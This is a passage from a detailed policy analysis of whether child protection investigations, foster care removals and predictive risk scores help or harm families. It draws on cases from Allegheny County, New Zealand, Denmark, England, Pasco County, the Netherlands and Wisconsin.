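Rittenhouse and colleagues found that injuries fell and preventive care rose among investigated children, with similar effects for boys and girls, for each race and across ages. Independent Women (2025), a conservative group that welcomed the findings, reports that investigated children were 33 percent less likely to have an injury-related Medicaid claim, mainly because they had fewer injuries at home. Check-ups rose by 28 percent and immunisations by 30 percent.

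In absolute terms, the chance of an injury fell by 6 percentage points. If both figures describe the same estimate, about 18 in 100 similar children without an investigation had an injury claim within two months, presumably most for ordinary accidents. Investigating 100 more children like these would mean about six fewer with a treated injury and, if Connecticut is any guide, a frightened parent in nearly every home.

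The fall in injuries could also mean that parents hid them. Medicaid claims record only injuries that were treated, and a parent under investigation has a reason not to take a bruised child to a doctor, who must by law report suspected abuse. The rise in check-ups shows that parents weren't avoiding doctors altogether, but an investigator is likely to ask for a check-up, while a visit about a hurt wrist could prompt another report. The fall was concentrated in injuries at home, which we would expect if homes became safer, but also if parents hid what happened there. Injuries too severe to hide would be a better test, though they may be too rare around a single cut-off to give a clear answer. I think safer homes are the likelier explanation, because it would be odd for parents to seek out so many extra appointments while hiding a child's injuries.

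The improvement seems to last only for the 60 days when an investigation is likely to be open. Rittenhouse and colleagues concluded that neither removal nor a parent's arrest explained it. They suggest that parents take more care because a social worker with the power to remove the child may visit unannounced. If so, the threat that kept a Connecticut mother awake also protected some of these children, and an agency could not easily take away the threat without losing the protection.

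Williams (2025), who argues against public schools' role in reporting abuse, concludes from the short effect that reporting a child earlier does not reduce abuse, because each case gets only about two months of protection. That goes too far, because a vaccination prompted by an investigation still protects the child afterward, and an investigation can uncover something serious enough for a court to act on. But the short effect does weaken any claim that one visit solves a family's problems.

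Parents just above the cut-off were also more likely to go to jail, which the researchers take as a sign that investigators uncover crime in the home. Jailing a parent could protect a child from a violent father, but it could be disastrous for a child whose mother was the only earner. The jailing also adds to the family's file, which the tool uses to calculate the next score.

These results apply to families near the top of the scale whose investigation depended on the default rule. That makes them suitable for judging the rule, but they are poor evidence about families that score 6, where a visit may reduce less danger and cause just as much fear.

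A gentler visit might protect children as well as a full investigation does. Most states now send some families down this softer track, and Keo, a researcher at the University of Minnesota, links the change to complaints that the traditional investigation was inflexible and adversarial. Allegheny's cut-off can't show whether the gentler visit works as well, because the default there is a full investigation. If parents took more care because they feared their children would be removed, a less threatening visit might achieve less.

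Independent Women criticises New York City for moving more cases into a programme of voluntary support, and lists several children who died there in the past two years. The deaths are terrible, but a list can't show that the programme caused them. Showing that would require comparing the death rate among families sent to the programme with the rate among similar families whom the city investigated.

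### When the agency opens a case

In Fong's study, the agency opened a case on seven of the 37 families so that a worker could monitor whether the parents attended services. Some of the professionals who had reported families wanted the agency to put this pressure on parents. A school social worker told Fong that parents who had turned down a service from her might accept it from the agency out of "nervousness and fear".

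It is hard to tell whether the pressure of monitoring works, because families with open cases are already in more trouble, and a simple comparison would make monitoring look harmful. Some agencies assign caseworkers nearly at random, and some caseworkers open cases more readily than others, so comparing families by the caseworker they were assigned is fairer. *Child Welfare System Contact and Voting* (White, Grimon and colleagues, 2025) used this method to test whether an opened case or a removal makes parents withdraw from public life. Neither had a substantial effect on whether parents registered or voted.

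Fong is one of the researchers on that study, and its result is in some tension with her interviews. But parents could easily keep voting while no longer telling a midwife about depression. There is little evidence of either harm or benefit from an opened case, considered separately from the investigation before it.

### Removal and the luck of the investigator

Nobody doubts that removing a child causes immediate pain. In an emergency, staff can take a child without the parents' permission. In Wisconsin, a court must then hold a hearing within 48 hours, according to the Department of Children and Families' *Initial Assessment*. Fong (2023), in *‘No matter what I do, I’m not in control’*, calls losing a child this way a "devastating experience" for mothers, many of whom are already in difficulty, and describes a system that pays little attention to what they say.

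It is harder to tell whether removed children end up better or worse off than they would have been at home. They do badly on average, but they come from the most dangerous homes, so their outcomes alone don't show what removal did. Economists get round this by comparing investigators. Suppose an agency assigns cases by rota, and one investigator removes 50 of every 1,000 children while another removes 30. Since the families are alike, the extra 20 are children whose removal depended on who got the case. If 200 of the lenient investigator's 1,000 children are later arrested and only 196 of the strict one's, removal has prevented four arrests among those 20, lowering their arrest rate by 20 percentage points.

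The method works only if cases are assigned to investigators at random and strict investigators differ from lenient ones in no other way that affects children. If strict investigators also arrange more therapy, the estimated effect of removal will include the effect of the therapy. The estimate also covers only the 20 children whom a strict investigator would remove and a lenient one would not. It doesn't show how removal affects the 30 whom both would remove, some of whom might have died at home, or the 950 whom neither would.

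Researchers have used versions of this method in several places, with opposite results.

| Place | Children studied | Effect of removal on children in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Aged 5 to 15 when investigated | More delinquency and arrests, less work later |
| Rhode Island | Young children | Better test scores for girls, no clear effect for boys |
| Michigan | School age | Safer, better results at school, fewer adult arrests and prison terms |
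| Sweden | Children in court cases | Worse health and more early deaths |

The Illinois results come from Joseph Doyle, whose 2007 paper introduced the approach and for years was the main evidence that foster care harms children at the margin of placement. The Michigan result on crime comes from Baron and Gross's *Is There a Foster Care-To-Prison Pipeline?* (2022). They note that nearly a fifth of American prisoners have been in foster care, but show that placement substantially reduced the chance of prison for Michigan children at that margin. Ronja Helénsdotter published the Swedish study in 2024.

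These results needn't contradict each other, because the borderline cases differ from place to place. If an agency removes children readily, its borderline cases are children in only moderate danger, and removal protects them from little. The borderline cases are in worse homes where an agency removes few children. Illinois in the 1990s was also unusual among American states, and practice has changed since. In Michigan, most children went back to their parents and the gains appeared after they returned, which suggests that the parents had changed something while the children were away. Swedish courts can place teenagers because of their own crime or drug use, so some of the Swedish children may have faced different problems from those of a neglected six-year-old.

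For an American agency today, I would give the Michigan results the most weight because they are recent and come from a system with short foster care stays. They seriously weaken the view that removal nearly always harms children. They don't show that agencies should remove more children than Michigan did, and they leave out the distress of children and parents, which arrest records don't measure.

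Removal studies are also of little use for judging most of the visits that a screening score prompts, because few of those visits end in a removal. They are more relevant to scores used after an investigation has opened. In the Northampton trial, staff who saw scores placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care. Whether that was good for the children depends on which of the places in the removal studies Northampton resembles.

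### What it costs to close a report

Closing a report without an investigation most harms families whose children are in danger. Grimon and Mills calculated from California's records for 2014 to 2019 that most children confirmed as victims for the first time had been reported before but not investigated. Defenders of risk scores rely heavily on this finding because it suggests that screeners without a score close many reports that they should investigate.

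This striking figure is a share of confirmed victims, so it doesn't show how often a closed report came before a confirmed case. Suppose that 100 children are confirmed as victims and 60 of them had an earlier report that staff closed. If staff closed 600 reports in all, one in ten came before a confirmed case, and visiting all 600 families might well be worthwhile. If they closed 6,000, it was one in a hundred, but the headline figure would still be 60%. Some of the 60 children may also have been safe at the time of the first report, so a visit then would have found nothing.

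In California, young children whose reports the agency had closed without investigating were far more likely to later die of an injury than unreported children from similar backgrounds, and the risk was greatest for those reported for physical abuse. So a closed report is a warning sign, even if most closed reports are not followed by harm. The finding also supports rules like Pennsylvania's, which require an investigation when a report alleges abuse.

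Deaths carry the most weight in public argument. Riley and Mangual, in *The Radical Push to Dismantle Child Protective Services*, state that more than 2,000 American children die of maltreatment each year and that child protection or the police already knew most of the families. Agencies receive 4.4 million reports a year, or roughly 2,000 for every death. No screener or model can reliably pick out the children who will die, and visiting every reported family would frighten an enormous number of families for each life saved. Nobody can call that number too high without saying how many frightened families would be acceptable to save one child, and neither side does so.

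Most maltreatment is not fatal, but it can have lasting effects. *Child Welfare Involvement and Intergenerational Poverty*, by Thomas, Berger and colleagues, reviews research in which adults who were maltreated as children had lower incomes and more unemployment, and those who had suffered several kinds of maltreatment were three times as likely to live in poverty. Maltreated children often grow up poor, so childhood poverty must explain some of the difference. Even so, a missed case can harm a child far more than two months of unwelcome visits from a social worker would harm the parents, and critics who count only needless visits leave out the harm to the child.

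### Can a score that nobody sees stigmatise a family?

A label stigmatizes a person only if someone knows it and treats them differently because of it. In Allegheny, the screener and supervisor see the score, but the investigator, parents, school and neighbours do not. A score of 19 can therefore hurt a family there only through what it leads to, mainly the visit and its consequences. The family's ordinary case file probably causes more stigma, because the next investigator reads it and, in Connecticut at least, may treat a second report less leniently than a first.

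In Los Angeles, investigators see a flag on the highest-scoring families, which could change how they speak to a mother or interpret a messy kitchen. The county's results don't show whether this happens. Researchers could test it by giving investigators family histories with or without the flag, then asking parents how the visits went.

Apart from any stigma, secret scoring may wrong a parent by ranking her as a danger to her children based on old records, even if she never finds out, just as a false rumour wrongs someone who never hears it. No study of injuries or school results could answer that objection. ACLU of Washington (2023) objects, more practically, that parents who don't know what a tool concluded about them can't explain that they moved house to escape a violent partner, or that a mistaken diagnosis led to an earlier investigation. Telling parents their scores would let them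 correct such misunderstandings, but a mother who knew she had scored 19 might well be ashamed or afraid, whether or not anyone came to her door.

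## What happens when families are scored before anyone reports them?

A screening score ranks families whom somebody has already reported, so the agency would have had to make a decision about them anyway. An agency can also score families nobody has reported, such as every family with a newborn. A high score then becomes the reason for a first contact that might never have happened otherwise, so if scores increase intrusion at all, this use is the most likely to do so.

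The evidence so far is mixed. Officials in New Zealand and in the Danish municipality of Gladsaxe stopped their schemes before staff had approached any family. English councils went further but seem to have published little about what happened to the families they flagged. Allegheny County now scores newborns and selects about a fifth of their families for outreach, and investigations of infants there have fallen since the scoring began.

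### New Zealand's unfinished experiment

In 2011 New Zealand's social development minister, Paula Bennett, asked the public in a video whether they were willing for all children to be "tracked at birth". A year later the government disclosed that researchers at the University of Auckland had built a prototype model from benefit and child protection records. Their leader was Rhema Vaithianathan, who later led the design of the Allegheny tool. Jørgensen, Webb and colleagues (2021), in *Three Roads to Rome*, tell the story and compare it with events in England and Denmark. (Keddell, whose criticisms of scoring appear above, is one of the authors.)

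The ministry's own feasibility study found problems with linking the records and with treating contact with the agency as a stand-in for abuse. Tim Dare, who would later review the Allegheny tool, raised concerns about privacy, stigma, ethnic bias and false positives, but thought the ministry could mitigate them. Wexler (2016) was blunter about false positives, writing that the model wrongly predicted abuse more than half the time. That error rate would be indefensible if a flag were grounds for taking a child, but much less troubling if it were grounds for offering a parent childcare.

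The ministry then proposed to score every newborn, do nothing with the scores, and check later whether the predictions had come true. Anne Tolley, who replaced Bennett in September 2014, halted the study within weeks. The public learned of this only in July 2015, after Vaithianathan complained on the radio that the ministry was not using the tool across the whole population. Tolley said children were not lab rats and objected that officials would have identified high-risk babies without stepping in to help them.

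Jørgensen and colleagues rightly point out that no child would have lost a service because of the study, but Tolley had noticed a real difficulty. The cleanest way to test a model is to make predictions without acting on them, which leaves the agency with a list of babies it believes to be in danger. She also disliked the alternative of acting on them, which she described as "people with clipboards knocking on people's doors". Jørgensen and colleagues also suspect an electoral motive, since a model covering every birth would have flagged some of her party's middle-class voters. Nobody received a visit because of a score, and the plan ended for reasons that had little to do with the model's accuracy.

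### Gladsaxe and the problem of linking records

The Danish municipality of Gladsaxe planned to combine data on health, abuse, home address and ethnicity to find children at risk of becoming socially vulnerable. Lisbeth Zornig, a former chair of the Danish government's children's council, argued that local authorities should use whatever means they needed to find maltreated children. Opponents questioned whether the plan was lawful and expected families to lose trust in social workers. Gladsaxe paused the project because of legal doubts about linking and using the data, and was waiting for lawmakers to change the rules.

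This legal obstacle is much greater for families nobody has reported. Eileen Munro, an emeritus professor at the London School of Economics, explains the English rule in *Predictive analytics in child protection* (2019). Professionals may share confidential records without consent when there is concern that a child is suffering, or is likely to suffer, significant harm. A report supplies that concern. Without a report, the only ground for concern would be the score, which the agency can't calculate until it has linked the records.

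Meanwhile, other Danish municipalities were developing models to help screen incoming reports, and Vaithianathan sat on the scientific advisory board of one project. Whatever their faults, these models score families the authorities already have to consider.

### English councils and the value of a flag

Researchers at Cardiff University identified 53 of England's 152 local authorities responsible for children's services that were using predictive tools in 2018. That figure overstates how common risk scores were, because it includes software that only matched records from different services.

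Councils had financial reasons to try these tools. Central government had cut its grants for local services by 60 percent on average since 2010. It also ran the Troubled Families Programme, which paid councils for identifying a family as troubled and then showing improvement in school attendance, crime or antisocial behaviour, and employment. Jørgensen and colleagues argue that this encouraged councils to link their data and look for eligible families. If so, finding more families brought in money whether or not their children were in danger, which is a better reason to expect over-intervention than any flaw in a model.

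In 2019, Liverpool's council and a data company, Sentinel Partners, proposed a system whose warning signs included a housing association tenancy, benefit claims, a single adult in the home and several changes of school. *Pre-problem families* (Edwards, Gillies and colleagues, 2024) describes it as one example of moving from what is happening in a family to what "hasn't happened but might". Most of these signs relate to being poor or raising a child alone, and none to how a parent treats a child.

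Hackney, in London, bought a tool from Xantura to identify children at risk of abuse or neglect, but dropped it because it did not "realise the expected benefits". In 2020 the What Works Centre for Children's Social Care, which tests methods used by English social workers, tried machine-learning models on several councils' data and found no evidence that they predicted risk well. Jørgensen and colleagues wrote a year later that development was continuing relatively unimpeded. The government supports councils in using AI for children's social care, but *Predictive AI in children's social care*, by the family law barrister Baljinder Bath, argues for a pause.

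No council seems to have published how many families its staff approached because of a flag, so it is hard to tell whether any of this increased contact. Child protection investigations in England doubled in the decade from 2010, and those that found no harm tripled. Most of the rise must have causes other than the models, because by 2018 researchers had found predictive tools of any kind in only about a third of councils.

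Edwards and colleagues asked British parents what they thought of being scored. They held nine focus groups with 36 parents, most of whom had used only everyday services, and interviewed 23 others who had received family support or intervention. Some parents saw advantages, and one thought that for a struggling family it was "probably good to be flagged up". Many worried that the data could be wrong, that the scores could raise false alarms or miss children at risk, and that past trouble could count against them permanently. The sample is small and the parents were mostly discussing hypothetical cases, so the study shows the range of opinion but not how common each view is.

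### How Allegheny scores newborns

Allegheny County has gone furthest in scoring unreported families, and it has a strong reason for trying. Between 2009 and 2016, almost 80 percent of the county's deaths and near-deaths from abuse or neglect involved children under three. In about half of those cases nobody had ever reported the family, so no screening decision, with or without a score, could have helped the child.

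The county launched Hello Baby in September 2020. Every family with a newborn can use a website, a helpline and a texting service, and a model selects some families for more support. Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and Benavides-Prado (2020), in *Implementing the Hello Baby Prevention Program in Allegheny County*, describe how they built the model from data on 52,520 births between 2012 and 2015. It estimates the chance that a court will remove a child from home before the child's third birthday. Courts removed 18 in every 1,000 of the children in the data by that age. The table shows how the model performed on births held back for testing.

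| Tier | What the family is offered | Share of births | Share of all later removals | Children later removed, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | A social worker and a family engagement specialist | 5% | 54.1% | 20 |
| Family Support | Outreach from a neighbourhood family centre | 24% | 42.6% | 3.2 |
| Universal | Website, helpline, texting service | 71% | 3.3% | Under 0.1 |

The AUC was 0.92, far above the screening tool's 0.76, presumably in part because most new parents have no record with the courts, the jail or child protection, so a model can easily give them low scores. Reported families, which the screening tool scores, are much more alike. Despite the high AUC, 80 of every 100 Priority children were false alarms, meaning that no court later removed them. Even a perfect model would have produced 64, because the tier holds 5 percent of births and only 1.8 percent of children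 were removed.

Defenders can fairly compare risk scores with the broader criteria many programmes use to offer help, such as being a teenage mother or being on Medicaid. Children of teenage mothers were 3.6 times as likely as other children to be removed, while children in the Priority tier were 22 times as likely. If a programme prevented one removal in ten, offering it to 1,000 families at random would prevent about two removals, while offering it to 1,000 Priority families would prevent 20. *Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Families for Prevention Services*, a journal article about Hello Baby, makes the same argument about cost.

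The model is less likely to identify families unknown to the child protection agency, though such families inspired it. Of its 59 variables, 17 come from the agency's files on the parents, including reports from their own childhoods that it closed without investigating. Unknown families have no such files. The Priority tier covered 5 percent of births and 23 percent of the children who died or nearly died from accidents, violence or maltreatment, so most of those children were outside it.

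The designers also tried to avoid the screening tool's bias towards people who use public services. They left out records of mental health and addiction treatment and used only data that could in principle cover everyone. But the 59 variables include whether private insurance paid for the birth, whether the mother received food aid from a federal programme for low-income mothers, and whether she had lived in the county's public housing. These variables cover rich and poor families alike, but they also show which families are poor.

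About 10 percent of non-White newborns fell in the Priority tier, compared with 3 percent of White newborns. Courts later removed 25 percent of the White children in that tier and 16 percent of the non-White children. Judged by removals, the outcome it was built to predict, the model flagged non-White families too readily. Vaithianathan and colleagues reply that the two groups had similar rates of other troubles, such as homelessness or a mother being jailed, and that the flag brings a benefit. If it does, non-White families are getting somewhat more than their share of help, but if it brings surveillance, the same figures are evidence of discrimination.

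### Is the help voluntary?

Putnam-Hornstein told TalkPoverty (2019) that the process was "truly voluntary from start to finish". This is true of the services, since the county promises not to report any family for declining them, and most families the model selects do decline or never respond.

The scoring is voluntary only in that parents can opt out. Hospital staff are supposed to tell them about it, and a postcard follows a few weeks after the birth. Parents then have 20 days to opt out online or by phone, and the county scores everyone who doesn't. A mother with a three-week-old baby could easily miss the postcard. Asking her to opt in would solve that, but the county chose to presume consent because the families it most wants to reach are probably the least likely to send back a form.

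The protocol then allows for five attempts to reach the mother, beginning with a text message, and one county outreach worker offers nappies or wipes straight away. A mother called Destiny turned down services in hospital but accepted when a Hello Baby worker contacted her. She later caught up on her bills, found a new job and was glad they had tried again. Other parents may have meant it when they first refused. *Hello Baby*, Lysy's retelling of a federal evaluation, quotes a manager whose team had to show its funder that it had made every effort, and wondered how long to pursue families who were "evidently" not interested.

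According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Hello Baby Update* (2023), 30,682 babies were born in the county between September 2020 and June 2023. The county identified 6,218 families for extra outreach, of whom 2,355 enrolled and more than 3,800 did not. The department reports that no family objected to being contacted, but a parent who resents a text message from the county may ignore it without complaining.

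The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2020) gave staff an explanation for parents who ask how they got on the list. Staff can tell them that the model shows how likely a family is to have "future involvement with the County's child welfare system". This is candid, but a new mother might hang up on hearing it.

### The wall between Hello Baby and investigations

The county's main safeguard is a promise to keep the model separate from child protection. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Hello Baby Frequently Asked Questions* (2020) told parents that child welfare staff would never have access to the model's results and that nobody would use them in screening or investigating a report. After an outside reviewer asked for a binding public pledge, the department pledged to use the model only for voluntary services "as described here and updated over time". The department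 can change that pledge more easily than a legislature can repeal a law, but nothing suggests that the county has broken it.

Some of what the department told parents was nevertheless wrong, or at least contradicted by the model's designers. The department wrote in the FAQ that it would not keep the information the model generated, and that nothing would show a service provider that the model had picked a family. In the same year, Vaithianathan and colleagues wrote that the county would keep the data permanently for research, accessible only to analysts, and would mark referrals generated by the model so that staff could identify them. Neither practice is sinister, but parents deciding whether to opt out deserved an accurate account.

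The promise also covers only the score, not the fact that a family took part. The department concedes that an investigator who learns of a family's participation while taking its history might infer a high risk, but adds that families also join by other routes, which makes the inference unreliable. Information does move in the other direction, because the model uses child protection files. In 2022 the county moved much of the outreach from its partner organisations to central teams. At least one of the people who text new mothers works for the Department of Human Services, which also runs child protection.

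A bigger concern is that home visitors are mandated reporters. When asked whether joining Hello Baby made a report more likely, the department answered "possibly". Vaithianathan and colleagues cite a finding by Drake and colleagues that extra contact with service providers adds few reports, but the Drake study followed families who had already been reported. A visitor might see more that is new in a home that no professional had entered before.

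Some mothers worry, before anyone visits, that they might lose their children. One, Latasha, told hospital staff that she was struggling to afford food and childcare, then wondered whether she had said too much. Two weeks later she received a basket of snacks and baby supplies with an invitation to call. She later received counselling for postnatal depression, help with rent after she became homeless, and parenting instruction, and within 13 months she had bought a home. The county chose her story for publicity, so it is weak evidence about the average family, but it shows that help offered this way can reach someone who fears the agency.

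### Did contact with investigators rise?

Much of the contact that critics fear would have happened anyway. The county expected about 40 percent of Priority families to have an open child protection case when the baby was born. Slides from the programme's evaluators, Allegheny County's *Hello Baby* (2024), cover 495 babies born in 2021 and placed in the highest tier. Of these, 177 were investigated before Hello Baby became involved and 16 went straight into care. Hello Baby reached 115 first, and neither service had contact with the other 187. In the middle tier, Hello Baby reached 836 families first and investigators reached 276 first.

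Hello Baby was still a pilot in part of the county then, which explains some of the gap. It was also slow because the model needed birth records: the median time from birth to Hello Baby's involvement was 28 days, compared with 13.5 for an investigation. In autumn 2023 the county introduced a version that works without birth records. Even so, these figures suggest that the highest scores go largely to families whom investigators already know or soon will, and that the new contact is mostly with families who have mid-range scores.

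The county at first limited the top tier to families scoring 20, then added those scoring 19 because the two groups looked alike. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Fiscal Year 2026-27 Needs-Based Plan & Budget* (2025) reports 1,830 newly enrolled families in a year and 3,166 active ones. So contact between the county and families of newborns has risen, as the programme intended. Critics claim that such contact leads to more investigations.

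In *Hello Baby*, the evaluators Huhr, Wulczyn and Zhou (2026) compared children born after the program launched with those born in earlier years, whether or not their families took part. For each period after birth, they estimated the probability that a child not yet investigated would be investigated. Investigations and substantiated investigations both fell, by more than chance would easily explain, while placements in foster care did not change. This is decent evidence that Hello Baby has not driven a large rise in investigations.

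The evidence that Hello Baby caused the fall is weaker. The program launched in the first year of the pandemic, when fewer professionals saw babies in person, and the national rate of investigation has dropped since 2018. A larger fall with other causes could hide a modest rise caused by home visitors' reports. Huhr and colleagues want to see the change last before making a stronger causal claim.

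Even if the programme did cause the fall, it could have done so in two ways, either of which critics of over-intervention should welcome. Families might have become safer because somebody helped them with rent and formula. Or hospital staff with a mild worry about a mother might now refer her to Hello Baby instead of calling the hotline. The unchanged number of placements fits the second explanation slightly better, since mild worries seldom end in removal.

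The county introduced Hello Baby in stages, which allows a better test. The programme began in the Mon Valley, spread to the eastern part of the county, and covered the whole county by October 2022. The evaluators could compare high-scoring families in areas with outreach to families with the same scores, in the same months, in areas still waiting for it. If the families with outreach were reported and investigated more often while their children were no safer, the critics would be right about voluntary help as well.

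## What happened when other public services scored families and children?

Police, tax officials, schools and housing offices have all flagged people as risks. The consequences depended mostly on how staff responded, and ranged from late-night visits by deputies to a place in supportive housing. The same is true in child protection, where a high score can lead to an investigation, closer supervision or an offer of nappies.

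### Two lists in Pasco County

The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, kept two lists, one built from school and child welfare records and the other from arrests. The repeated home visits and the lawsuit that followed concerned the arrest list.

The Tampa Bay Times revealed the school list in 2020. The office combined pupils' grades, attendance and discipline with the state's child welfare database and its own police records, then rated each pupil from "on track" to "critical" in 16 categories. A single D on a report card was enough for an "at risk" rating, as was having been abused, having seen violence at home or having a parent in prison. The schools had more than 30,000 pupils, and 420 of them were on the list. The office did not tell the children or their parents, and the schools superintendent said he had not known the office used his district's data to look for future criminals.

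The office said the list only helped school officers offer mentoring and resources, and gave fishing trips and free clothes as examples. Five passages in its manual for deputies mentioned finding likely criminals, and the manual encouraged school officers to look for "the seeds of criminal activity". Since the office would not release the list, nobody outside the office can tell how officers treated the pupils on it. In 2011, when a similar effort began, school officers made hundreds of home visits to at-risk children. They offered support, but they also asked about local crimes and arrested children who had broken curfew or probation orders.

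This case is more a warning about how agencies reuse records than about predictive models. Florida gave police access to its child welfare database to investigate abuse and find missing children, but the sheriff's office used it to mark abused children as possible offenders. Allegheny's pledge about Hello Baby scores is meant to prevent that kind of reuse.

In May 2021, Pasco County Schools announced that school officers would lose access to grades, attendance, discipline records and the district's own early warning flags, though one sheriff's analyst kept access. The change came during a federal investigation into whether sharing this data was legal (Associated Press, 2021).

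### What the sheriff admitted

The arrest list named "prolific offenders". The Tampa Bay Times' *Targeted* describes how people gained points for each arrest, even if prosecutors dropped the charges, and for being a suspect. Their scores rose further if they appeared in five or more police reports, even as witnesses or victims. Every three months, analysts picked about 100 people from the computer's ranking. Over roughly five years, the list included 946 people, at least one in ten of them under 18, and deputies made more than 12,500 checks on them.

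One 15-year-old had a single arrest, for taking motorised bicycles from carports, and already had a probation officer. Deputies went to his home at least 21 times in about five months. When families would not cooperate, deputies looked for minor violations such as long grass or a missing house number. A former corporal said his captain had ordered him to make people want to move away. Of 21 families the newspaper interviewed, two had no complaints and one was not bothered, but the other 18 called the visits unhelpful or unbearable.

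The visits brought no obvious gain in safety. Property crime fell in Pasco by about as much as in the seven largest police areas nearby, and violent crime rose only in Pasco. This comparison is rough, but such an intrusive programme ought to have produced better results.

A young woman on the list and three parents of listed children sued in 2021. In its *Order* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida held that the written policies were not unconstitutional on their face. It rejected some claims and left the main question, whether the visits had violated these people's rights, for trial.

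The sheriff settled for $105,000 in December 2024, just before the trial. In the *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024), both sides accept that checks at the four plaintiffs' homes went beyond any visitor's right to knock on a door and "directly and substantially" interfered with family relationships, though the sheriff "denies liability". *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024), written for the Institute for Justice, which represented the plaintiffs, calls this an admission of three constitutional violations. The sheriff's office called the settlement a financial decision, according to a local news report, *Pasco County Sheriff’s Office Settles Predictive Policing Case*. No court ruled against the programme, and the settlement does not cover the school list.

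By then the checks had almost stopped, falling from 229 in 2021 to two in 2022. In January 2023 the office began naming "focused offenders" instead. It chooses them without a numerical score, and deputies may still visit them, though not at random.

Pasco is weak evidence about ordinary screening scores, because deputies went to people's homes without any new allegation and partly to put pressure on them. In Allegheny somebody must first report the family, and the investigator is there to check on a child. Pasco is still relevant in one respect, because a model like Allegheny's would count a report made out of spite like any other. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida noted evidence that a deputy might have reported two of the parents to child protection for that reason.

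### Did Dutch benefit demands lead to removals?

The Dutch childcare benefit scandal did much more damage, mainly through debt. The tax office, which paid the benefit, used a risk model to pick some applications for checks, alongside other methods that put whole groups of parents under suspicion. It reclaimed a whole year's benefit over small errors, such as a missing signature, and denied many parents a workable repayment plan. One mother in The Hague had to repay 40,000 euros in two years. She became depressed, the authorities took her 13-year-old son into care, and she had no contact with him for four months.

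Her case appears in *Erfenis van onrecht* (2025), the report of the Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen, an independent commission on removals among the affected families. The report gives two official counts. Statistics Netherlands (CBS) estimated that 2,090 children of victims, about 3 percent, were in compulsory care at some point between January 2015 and June 2022. The justice ministry's lists, updated in December 2024, show 3,532 children for whom a judge had authorised removal.

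Neither figure shows how many removals the scandal caused. The ministry's lists have no removal dates, so some children may have left home before their parents' trouble with the tax office began. Both counts also omit placements that parents formally agreed to, sometimes because officials had threatened to go to court. The commission suspects the number of removals connected with the scandal is considerably higher.

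Testing whether the demands led to more court orders requires a comparison with otherwise similar families whom the tax office left alone. CBS's *Jeugdbescherming en de toeslagenaffaire* (2022) compared just under 5,000 people whom the tax office had wronged between 2012 and 2018, first with other households that had received childcare benefit, and then with a smaller group matched on background characteristics. It examined supervision and guardianship orders, which include most compulsory removals, over the three years after the first wrongful correction.

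Victims' families already faced more child protection orders than other benefit families before the tax office wronged them, largely because more of them were single parents or had low incomes. Afterwards their rate did not rise significantly, and it was no higher than in the matched group. Inspectie JenV (2023), the justice inspectorate that commissioned the study, reported that victims' families were four times as likely as usual to have a child under supervision or guardianship. On this evidence, most of that difference comes from the families' earlier circumstances.

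The study is good evidence against a large average effect, but it could have missed a smaller one. If 200 of 5,000 families (4 percent) would have received an order anyway, and the matched group also had 5,000 families, chance alone could make the two groups differ by about 40 families. The study could therefore easily miss a rise of a fifth. If the demands had raised removals by that much, they would account for about 350 of the 2,090 children. CBS also did not know how much each family had to repay, so families who owed 1,500 euros would dilute any effect of a 50,000-euro demand. Inspectie JenV went too far in concluding that the scandal had not raised the risk, because CBS had only found no evidence that it did.

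The commission reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It held formal conversations with 35 children and 64 parents, consulted about 25 experts and studied case files. It concluded that in almost all the families it spoke to, the scandal had upset life at home so badly that a removal eventually followed. Parents lost work, fell out with each other or became ill under the strain. The commission thought most of these removals would probably not have happened if somebody had dealt with the effects earlier.

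These interviews show how a debt can end in a removal, but not how often. The families who spoke to the commission were probably those who saw a connection between the scandal and losing their child, and the commission had no comparison group. It also wanted more data on the families' circumstances, which CBS declined to supply. Both findings can be right, since the demands could have led some families to lose their children without noticeably changing the average for thousands of others.

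This evidence does not isolate the effect of the risk model, because CBS studied victims regardless of how the tax office had selected them. The harm came from what the office did after selecting them. If it had asked parents for the missing signature, being selected by the same model would have caused little more than irritation.

The Dutch figures are a poor guide to what a screening score does to a family, because child protection scores do not create debts. The figures are more relevant to the data that models learn from. The commission found that social workers often did not analyse why a family was in trouble, and so did not address the debts. A model trained on those removals could learn that indebted parents are dangerous, when in some cases the state had created the debt.

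### A warning that changed little in Wisconsin

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System predicts whether younger pupils will finish school on time and passes the results to their schools, which decide what to do. A 2023 evaluation by Juan Perdomo and colleagues, using nearly a decade of data, found that it ranked pupils accurately by risk. The flags may have raised graduation rates by a few percent, but the evaluation could not rule out an effect of zero. The researchers argued that the state could direct help just as well by choosing schools and districts instead of individual pupils, because a pupil's surroundings account for so much of the risk.

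In the same year, the news outlet The Markup reported that the system raised false alarms more often for Black and Hispanic pupils than for White ones, and that its labels might be worsening teachers' views of pupils. The concern about teachers is reasonable, but it is based on journalists' reporting rather than a measured change in how teachers behaved.

The weak effect on graduation should carry over to child protection fairly well. Colorado teams often dismissed scores they weren't required to follow, and a flag can't help a child if the school or agency has nothing to offer. The worry about teachers applies more to Los Angeles, where investigators see the flag, than to Allegheny.

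### When a high score brings a service

Allegheny County also scores homeless people, and a high score moves a person up the queue for help. The county introduced the Allegheny Housing Assessment in 2020 to replace a 45-minute interview that asked about drug use and mental illness. Three models use county records to estimate the chance that a person will, within a year, go to jail, enter hospital for a mental health or addiction crisis, or make at least four emergency room visits. The county combines the results into a score from 1 to 10.

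If the county has too little data on someone, staff ask a shorter set of questions and use whichever score is higher. Cheng, Drayton and colleagues (2024) studied 6,542 assessments of single adults between January 2018 and March 2022 in *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing*. The table shows how many led to a place with a housing provider, which includes a caseworker and help with housing but does not guarantee a home.

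| Share given a place | Black clients | White clients |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new score | 14.5% | 17.6% |
| After, all clients | 19.5% | 23.3% |
| After, clients asked the extra questions | 15.4% | 30.0% |
| After, everyone else (calculated from the rows above) | About 20% | About 21% |

More Black and White clients received a place, but the racial gap did not shrink. The old interview had scored White clients higher on average, while the new score rated the two groups about equally. Among people scored from records alone, Black and White clients received places at similar rates. The gap persisted mainly among people who answered the extra questions. White clients were twice as likely to be in that group, mostly because the county held less data on them. Within it, they were also about twice as likely to get a place.

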